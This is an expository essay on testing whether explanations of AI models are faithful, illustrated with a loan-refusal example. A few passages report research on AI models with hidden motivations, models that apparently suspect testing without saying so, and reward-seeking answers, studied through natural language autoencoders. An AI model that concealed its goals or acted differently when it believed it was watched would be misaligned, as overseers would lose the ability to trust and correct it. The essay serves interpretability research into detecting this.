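An intervention changes part of an input to test what an explanation implies would happen. The lender takes a refused applicant with a low income and a flagged postcode and raises only the income. The model still refuses. The lender then restores the original income and changes the postcode to an unflagged one, and the model approves. Both results match explanation B and contradict explanation A. Each altered application is complete and could have come from a real person, so this test avoids the unnatural inputs of deletion tests.

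Changing one input at a time can mislead when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a flagged postcode or an unpaid debt. If an applicant has both, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. The evaluator also has to change both together.

Written reasons need an extra step, because someone must first work out what they imply. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does this for questions designed to reveal social bias. In one, the model must say which of two women on a conference panel knew her material, and one of the women uses a wheelchair. The researchers compare the actual effect of each detail in a question on the answer with the effect that the model's explanation implies, and they measure faithfulness as the correlation between the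 two. The correlation would be lower if the wheelchair had a large effect but the explanation left it out.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, used interventions to check reports written for doctors. A model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and language models wrote the reports from its importance scores. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records and hid the results of expensive tests, such as brain scans. The reports sometimes stated whether getting a missing test would change the prediction, which Kamalov could check by restoring the hidden result and running the model again.

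These statements were correct in only 27 to 41 per cent of cases. After Kamalov added a step that checked claims against the model, accuracy rose to 69 per cent for freely downloadable language models and 99.9 per cent for a commercial one. A doctor who found the original reports clear and sensible could not have noticed the errors and might have ordered the wrong test.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also intervene on them. Šekrst and Geld recount how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and a map of its computation showed the "Texas" feature becoming active first. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

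If the "Texas" feature had only been a by-product of reading the word "Dallas", replacing it would have left the answer unchanged. The experiment is therefore evidence of what the feature does. An automated interpretability score can't provide this evidence, because a label can fit every passage on which a feature is active whether or not the model uses that feature.

The evidence has limits. The features belong to a substitute network that the researchers trained to imitate Claude, because its parts are easier to read. They used the substitute's features to make the change but observed the effect on Claude's own answer, so a badly mistaken explanation would probably have predicted an effect that didn't appear. Mapping the computation also takes a lot of human work for every prompt, and more than one explanation can correctly predict the results of the same interventions.

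### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders promise explanations of internal states without that work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they operate:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its internal state at one word and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
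2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives this list of numbers in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers of its own.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the two lists are close, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is

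1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average state).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a constant guess scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore start both copies on summaries written by Claude, which was asked to imagine what a model reading a given text would be "thinking about". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

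#### What reconstruction rewards

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld used an invented example to illustrate their objection that a text can identify a state without describing it correctly. The text says that a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. An intervention that changes the state could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different effects on the model's behaviour.

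An experiment on a small model supports their argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One began training on ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other on summaries that Claude deliberately filled with falsehoods. By the end of training, the first scored 0.70 for reconstruction and the second 0.68, yet a language model judged 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims to be false of the text given to Qwen.

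The ordinary autoencoder was not much better, with about 92 per cent of its claims judged false. Part of the reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67. A few true details can apparently be enough for a good reconstruction.

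These rates shouldn't be applied directly to Anthropic's larger models. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, given in the same article, 64 per cent of claims about a text's general theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. But Opus 4.6's reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of the small model whose claims were nearly all false.

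#### The developers' evidence

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing an explanation could change what Claude wrote. For the couplet about a rabbit, they edited the verbalizer's text, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's internal state. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and the intended new rhyme appeared about half the time.

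The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and altered Claude's state to match. After this change, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of state. The researchers call this a toy setting and report that the behaviour is sensitive to small details of the prompt.

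Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice of number. They question whether that state is a belief about rewards, as the researchers suggest, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs could respond to the change in the same way.

Other evidence comes from outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Anthropic also tested the method on a model trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated investigators that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data discovered the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared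 with less than 3 per cent for investigators with other tools. The texts can therefore provide useful leads, though most investigations still failed.

#### Stated limits and later tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims in the texts. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may also infer things the internal state doesn't contain. It reads one layer at a time and can't reveal the algorithm the model carries out. The researchers therefore give more weight to themes that recur across several words.

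The most important claims are the hardest to confirm independently. For example, the verbalizer's texts suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers found that such texts became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same result.

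Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the texts by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The texts became substantially more accurate, but only on claims the judge could check against what the model had been reading. In another test, the small model Qwen3-8B identified writers' native languages more accurately from the verbalizer's texts than from the writers' own essays. The texts can therefore reveal information that a model has but doesn't report when asked.

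Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the texts reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had influenced its answer. A language model then tried to infer this from the verbalizer's text. Its performance improved early in training but not afterwards, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much.

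They cite an earlier finding that natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that internal states may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a text could describe a state perfectly and still not explain the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which scores such texts with an independent reconstructor, defines faithfulness as truth about the state and makes no claim about the computation that follows.

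A lender that used such a text to write its refusal letters would therefore still have to change the postcode and rerun the model.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

The tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose a film review reads "Terrible, not good", and a model gives a 0.95 probability that it is negative. One explanation highlights "terrible" and another highlights "not". The table gives invented results for both explanations.

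| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The model's prediction hardly changes when "terrible" is removed, which leaves "not good", but it becomes uncertain when "not" is removed, which leaves "Terrible, good". The explanation that highlights "not" therefore does better on comprehensiveness. But "terrible" alone is enough for a confident prediction, so the explanation that highlights "terrible" does better on sufficiency.

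*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, from November 2026, proves that these two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that a third measure can give a ranking that differs from both. The third, called infidelity, checks how well importance scores predict the change in output when the input changes. Yang and colleagues report a similar conflict in practice. The explanations that scored best on a test of how many words must be removed before the model's decision changes could score worst on sufficiency.

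The November paper attributes the disagreement between the measures to the explanations themselves. A highlighted word might mean that the output depends on that word, or that the word is enough to produce the output, and either can be true without the other. Because the measures test different claims, better measurement alone won't make them agree, and someone has to decide what the explanation is supposed to tell its readers.

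The paper's main example is the letter that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The letter must give the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a method related to SHAP. The method takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved applicant, and divides it among the factors responsible. The letter then names the factors with the largest shares.

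Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

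The letter is faithful if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but it misleads readers who take it to name the changes that would help them most. The guidance has no rule for dividing an effect that two factors produce together, so a lender has to justify its choice by the letter's purpose.

Some explanations are still unfaithful by any reasonable measure. Suppose that a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and that the lender's model treats a missing postcode as unflagged. For a refused applicant with a low income, explanation A has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, which are the worst possible results, while explanation B has the best possible result on both measures. With a more complex model the measures may well conflict, so the lender should choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure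 favours the letter it already wants to send.

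## Checking whether other explanations fit equally well

Even if an explanation passes every test the lender has tried, a different explanation might pass them all too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single out its true value. Explanations of a model are non-identifiable when several incompatible ones pass the same tests equally well. The evidence then doesn't favour any of them, so although people may still prefer one, their preference can only show which is easier to understand or use.

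### Two explanations that no input can separate

Explanation B, "refused for postcode", does not specify how the model gets from a postcode to a decision. The lender's model looks the postcode up on a stored list. Explanation C is "the model computes the neighbourhood's past default rate and refuses above a threshold". Suppose the flagged postcodes are exactly those where more than 8 per cent of past borrowers failed to repay. A model that worked as C describes would then give the same output as the lender's model for every possible application.

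No behavioural test can show whether the model uses a list or a default rate. Both accounts would correctly predict every result, even if the lender ran the model on a million invented applicants or changed one input at a time. Since each result is equally probable under both accounts, no result changes the odds between them.

Evidence from inside the model could distinguish between them. If C were true, the model would contain a number for the default rate, and raising that number above the threshold would make the model refuse someone from an unflagged postcode. The lender's model contains no such number, so C is false.

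An applicant who believed C might expect to get a loan once the neighbours had repaid theirs, but the list stays the same until somebody edits it. If the lender added C to its user evaluation, readers would probably rate it well above B's 3.8, because unpaid loans are a more familiar reason for caution than a postcode alone. The ratings would again favour a false explanation, but unlike with explanation A, the records could never contradict it.

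Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the problem in general terms. Let *o* be everything anyone has observed and *z* the hidden mechanism. An explanation links the two through *q*(*z* | *o*), the probability of each mechanism given the observations, so that

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*).

Summing over all possible mechanisms gives the same *p*(*o*) for any *q*. Every choice of *q* therefore fits the observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind can't distinguish between them. For example, 1,000 recorded cases of a disease could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth. Counting the recorded cases more carefully wouldn't show which is right, but testing a random sample of the population could.

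### Counting the explanations of a small network

Looking inside the model is enough to separate B from C, but it doesn't always leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. An explanation had to state which logical steps, such as AND and OR, the network carries out, and which neurons carry out each step.

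Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In one, which they call "where-then-what", the researcher first finds a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then works out what its neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 interpretations in total.

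The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For instance, XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, the researcher runs the network on one input but gives some of its neurons the activations they had on another input, then makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and checks that the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Across the two, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's neurons.

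Increasing the middle layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

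The explanations probably conflict less deeply than these totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 45,543 may differ only in detail. But they also found that two different algorithms passed the same strict causal test on one network, and that finding is harder to dismiss.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

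*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. The paper argues that methods for explaining AI models produce similar illusions, and it distinguishes four kinds of failure. The loan examples in the table are not from the paper.

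| Failure | What goes wrong | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as which data the researchers sampled | Explanation A looks perfect in a sample of 20 applicants |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The lender considers only rules about income |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A stored list and a default rate predict the same decisions |
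| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | The lender cites readers' ratings as evidence of how the model decides |

Each failure needs a different remedy. More data reduces estimation error but doesn't fix non-identifiability. Comparing the model with a random version can expose a mismatch. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier used the internal states of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. It did better than guessing at every layer, but its results were not significantly better than those from 100 versions of BERT with random weights. So although the internal states contained the information, the classifier's success wasn't evidence that BERT had learned to compute it.

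The paper also gives a small example of non-identifiability. A network receives a 0 or a 1. Two internal parts, left and right, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher fixes the right part at 0, the left part alone still gives every output correctly, and the reverse is also true. "Only the left part matters", "only the right part matters" and "both matter" therefore all fit the results.

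Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, but here that would rule out the true one, "both parts matter", and give no reason to choose between "only the left part matters" and "only the right part matters". Further interventions solve the problem. If the researcher gives the network an input of 0 and forces the left part to 1, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only the right part mattered. Doing the same to the right part rules out "only the left part matters". This works because the researcher knows which parts to change. In a large network, finding interventions that would distinguish between the possible explanations is an unsolved problem.

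### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of neurons. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether removing a smaller or different group could have the same effect.

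Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that take two steps to answer. In the *Lion King* question, the model has to identify Simba before it can reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

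Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. Still, a researcher who found one of these subsets and called it the cause of the answer would often have missed another that worked as well.

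However, different circuits can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers varied how common the words were. Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of their performance.

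As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. Their copying circuits therefore seem to be several partial descriptions of one computation, so counting distinct circuits can overstate the number of real alternatives.

### Contradictory reports about one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such differences would change what a company reports about its model. The study tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", where the answer is "Ann". A researcher looking for the circuit responsible has to decide, for example, how to score connections, how to disable the rest of the model, and how large a circuit to accept.

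Mahale identified seven such choices, took the options for each from published work, and ran every combination. One option always crashed. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file under the EU's AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few parts of the model, mainly in its late layers.

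The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements. If *N* combinations lead to a statement and *n*꜀ of them lead to statement *c*, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

where the sum covers all the statements. The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six report one statement while four report another. Counting each pair in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. The six analysts form 6 × 5 = 30 pairs that agree, and the four form 4 × 3 = 12. The flip rate is 1 − 42/90 = 0.53. Even a five–five split would give only 0.56.

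For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent, spread over nine possible statements. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends on many parts, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, was that it depends on a few parts, mainly in the late layers. These contradict each other about where the behaviour comes from. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it. The most lenient version of the rule requires at least 80 per cent.

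Agreeing on a single setting would not solve the problem. The most influential choice was the measure used to evaluate circuits, and fixing it lowered the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered it more, to 27.5 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3 per cent, so the method does find something out about the model.

The 73.2 per cent figure gives every combination the same weight, but analysts would probably favour some of them, so it is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. It also comes from one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

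Many of the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size got only about 51 per cent of the examples right. Two explanations can't be equally good if one of them fails to reproduce the behaviour, so Mahale's flip rate reflects both non-identifiability and poor fit. The rate still shows that analysts who follow published methods could give contradictory accounts of the same model.

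Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding cannot account for the contradictions either. If Mahale's circuits all described the same computation, they should tend to succeed and fail on the same examples. But their agreement was hardly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

### Disagreement between methods that score inputs

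Conflicts are also common among the methods that most developers use, which score the importance of each input. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods. Almost all routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

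Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. One of their measures is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If three of LIME's top five features are also in SHAP's top five, the score is 0.6. A stricter measure counts a feature only if both methods also give it the same rank. Most pairs scored below 0.1 on this stricter measure for news articles. LIME and SHAP agreed much better on photographs, scoring 0.85 when the features were whole regions of the picture.

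The researchers showed 25 practitioners and academics pairs of conflicting explanations for a prediction that a defendant would reoffend, and asked which they would rely on. Participants cited a method's theory or publication date in 33 per cent of cases, and said that an explanation better matched their intuition in 32 per cent. In another 23 per cent, they said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness.

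Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition amounts to a user evaluation with a single participant, and it favours the more plausible one. Later work hasn't produced an accepted alternative. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), on explanations of text summaries, repeats the call for a systematic way to handle such conflicts.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that the methods often disagree because they measure different things. SHAP, for example, depends on what the model would do if a feature's value were missing, which can be defined in several ways. One version fills in the missing value from all applicants, while another uses only applicants who match on the known features. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but income and postcode are strongly correlated in the lender's records.

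The table applies both versions to a refused applicant with a low income and a flagged postcode. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

| What is known about the applicant | Average output, filling in from all applicants | Average output, filling in from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Low income | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Flagged postcode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

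With two features, SHAP scores each one by averaging what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If missing values come from all applicants, income adds nothing in either position, so it scores 0 and postcode scores 0.60. If they come from matching applicants, income adds 0.55 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 0.275. Postcode adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so it scores 0.325.

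Both calculations are correct. Filling in from all applicants shows what the model uses, while filling in from matching applicants shows how much each fact would help someone guess the decision. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that disagreements are often informative, and the one between these scores shows that income and postcode are correlated. But if the lender used the scores of 0.275 and 0.325 to list its reasons for a refusal, it would wrongly tell the applicant that income had played a part.

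Other conflicts are less serious than they look. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP can give different scores for different types of model that make the same predictions. Both sets of scores may be right, since two models can reach the same predictions in different ways. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of dividing a numerical feature into ranges before applying SHAP. In up to 94 per cent of cases, the scores changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so someone who only wanted to know which feature mattered most would have got much the same answer.

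### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A constructive empiricist, who accepts a theory because it fits the observations without believing its claims about what can't be observed, could work with either.

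The reply that an explanation need not be unique works for prediction but less well for control. A loan officer who only needs to know whom the model will refuse can assume that it uses either a list of postcodes or a default rate, because both predict the same refusals. A developer who wants to stop the model from refusing people in one postcode would delete an entry if she knew about the list, but if she believed the model used a default rate, she would look for a rate to adjust and not find one. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to say what the explanation is for.

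*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view of explanation, but still asks researchers to report all the explanations that fit, not an arbitrary one. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether the proposed action would be justified under each of them. The lender can safely tell an applicant that the model would have approved the same application from an unflagged address, because this is true whether the model uses a list or a rate. But it can't safely say that the neighbours' unpaid loans caused the refusal, because that is true only if C is true.

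Another reply is that several explanations can all be correct because they answer different questions. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) gives the example of a rainbow, which one person might explain from the laws of optics and another by following sunlight through the raindrops. The two sets of SHAP scores are compatible in the same way. But this reply can't account for Méloux and colleagues' results, because they fixed both the question and the kind of simplification before they counted explanations. Their two XOR algorithms are competing accounts of which steps one network carries out, just as a list and a default rate are competing accounts of how the lender's model uses a postcode.

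### When agreement between methods is evidence

Agreement between methods ought to be reassuring if disagreement is a warning. Schuster and Boge defend this idea by quoting the biologist Richard Levins, who said that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Every method simplifies, but methods that simplify in different ways are unlikely to make the same mistake.

The argument depends on the methods being independent. Suppose a method names postcode as the main factor 90 per cent of the time when postcode is the main factor, and 30 per cent of the time when it is not. If postcode and income seemed equally likely at the start, one such result raises the probability of postcode to 75 per cent. If three such methods were independent and all named postcode, they would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raise the probability to 96 per cent. If the three methods shared a flaw that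 made them always succeed or fail together, the probability would stay at 75 per cent.

Explanation methods that share a flaw are easy to find. Any method that fills in missing values from matching applicants will attribute the lender's refusals partly to income, so three such methods would agree with one another. The outline-tracing image methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested would also agree closely.

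Schuster and Boge therefore also require that the methods address the same question. Each method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones, and the methods must stop agreeing when the cases or models differ. The outline-tracing methods fail because they give much the same picture for a trained model and a random one. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and that researchers have not yet measured how often explanations that meet these conditions are correct.

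Developers can also train a model so that different methods give more similar explanations of it, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes one way to do this. When methods agree about such a model, some of the agreement is due to the training objective, so it is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

Even agreement between independent methods supports only what their explanations have in common. Several sound methods that studied the lender's model from outside would all point to postcode. This would be good evidence that the model uses postcode, but no evidence about whether it does so through a list or a default rate. The lender could state in its letters that the postcode led to the refusal, but should not say why the postcode counted until someone has looked inside the model.

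## Stating the conditions under which a user evaluation holds

A user evaluation covers particular people doing a particular task, with certain inputs and one version of the model. A scope condition states one of these limits, to show where the evaluator claims the result holds. Suppose 100 of the lender's loan officers gave explanation A its average rating of 6.1. They read "refused for low income" on a screen beside the files of ten refused applicants and judged how much sense it made. The lender was using the March version of its model. If the lender reports only that "explanation A is meaningful", readers may assume that applicants would agree, or that the explanation is good enough to put in a refusal letter.

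A scope condition limits a claim and cannot strengthen it. "Meaningful to loan officers" is a narrower claim than "meaningful", and neither means "true of the model". Even if everyone in the country found explanation A sensible for every purpose and every loan file, it would still misdescribe the model, which ignores income.

### Who the users were

People bring different knowledge to an explanation, so one group's reaction may not predict another's. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 computer science students with 22 doctors. Participants decided whether to recommend a series of image classifiers. For each one they saw a picture, a highlighted region that had supposedly led to the classifier's answer, and a score for the explanation's faithfulness.

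The researchers invented the classifiers and the explanations, so they could vary the faithfulness score separately from the position of the highlight. The score was either very low (0.05, for example) or very high (0.95), and the highlight either did or didn't fall where an expert would look. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much each factor raised the average answer, with an asterisk marking effects that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

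| Participants and pictures | Expert-like highlight, score high | Expert-like highlight, score low | High score, expert-like highlight | High score, other highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, chest X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, chest X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students taught to sex butterflies | 1.5* | 1.05* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Doctors not taught to sex butterflies | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8* |

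Doctors looking at X-rays cared mainly about whether the highlight agreed with what they knew. Students who had just learned to tell male from female monarch butterflies did the same with pictures of them, so the effect came from knowing the subject rather than from being a doctor.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with prior knowledge, and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is much stronger. Only one of the four effects of the faithfulness score on laypeople was significant, and neither of the two for X-rays was. Participants also saw the score on the screen, so they didn't have to detect unfaithfulness themselves. The score was meant to represent output agreement on inputs close to the picture, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

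These experts gave little weight to an explicit warning that an explanation was unfaithful, so their judgement that an explanation is meaningful may be no better evidence of its truth than customers' judgement. The lender's officers are experts of the same kind, and may like explanation A only because it fits what they know. Applicants who know less about lending might rate A and B more equally.

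### What they used the explanation for

Results can also change when the same people do a more realistic version of a task. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review purchases from an online shop, and reported that explanations made their decisions more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with the same analysts and three explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

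The researchers changed the conditions to match the analysts' real work. Half the purchases in the earlier study were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in the new one, as in the shop's data. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. Instead of accuracy, the researchers measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose, because approving a large fraudulent purchase costs the shop far more than blocking a small honest one.

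With only the purchase details and the model's risk score, the analysts lost 8.9 per cent of possible revenue and took 51 seconds per decision. With explanations added, they lost 9.7 to 11.6 per cent, depending on the method, though the differences were not significant. Two of the three methods added about 15 seconds per decision. Yet the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of rose by over ten percentage points.

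Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried "explanations" that named random or irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated this information much lower than the information in sensible explanations, but made about equally good decisions with either. They could therefore tell sensible explanations from nonsense, although the sensible ones didn't help them.

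There were only three analysts, and they saw the types of explanation in a fixed order, so practice may account for some differences in speed. The researchers also changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit. It could still be true that explanations helped three analysts classify a sample in which half the cases were fraudulent, as the earlier result found, but that doesn't show that explanations help fraud analysts in general.

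The lender's officers judged only whether explanation A made sense and never tried to use it, so no one could tell from their rating of 6.1 that advice to applicants based on A would fail.

### How the explanation was presented

Readers often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, and its form affects which ones they draw. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. They were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could make sure every explanation was faithful.

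Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open, choosing "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The table shows the share of participants who judged the settled statement correctly.

| Explanation | Right about what it stated | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of the prediction as two measurements vary | 85% | Whether those two matter most for this person |
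| Bar chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% | Whether raising a measurement raises the risk |
| A change that would have led to a low-risk prediction | 53% | Whether the measurements it mentions matter most |
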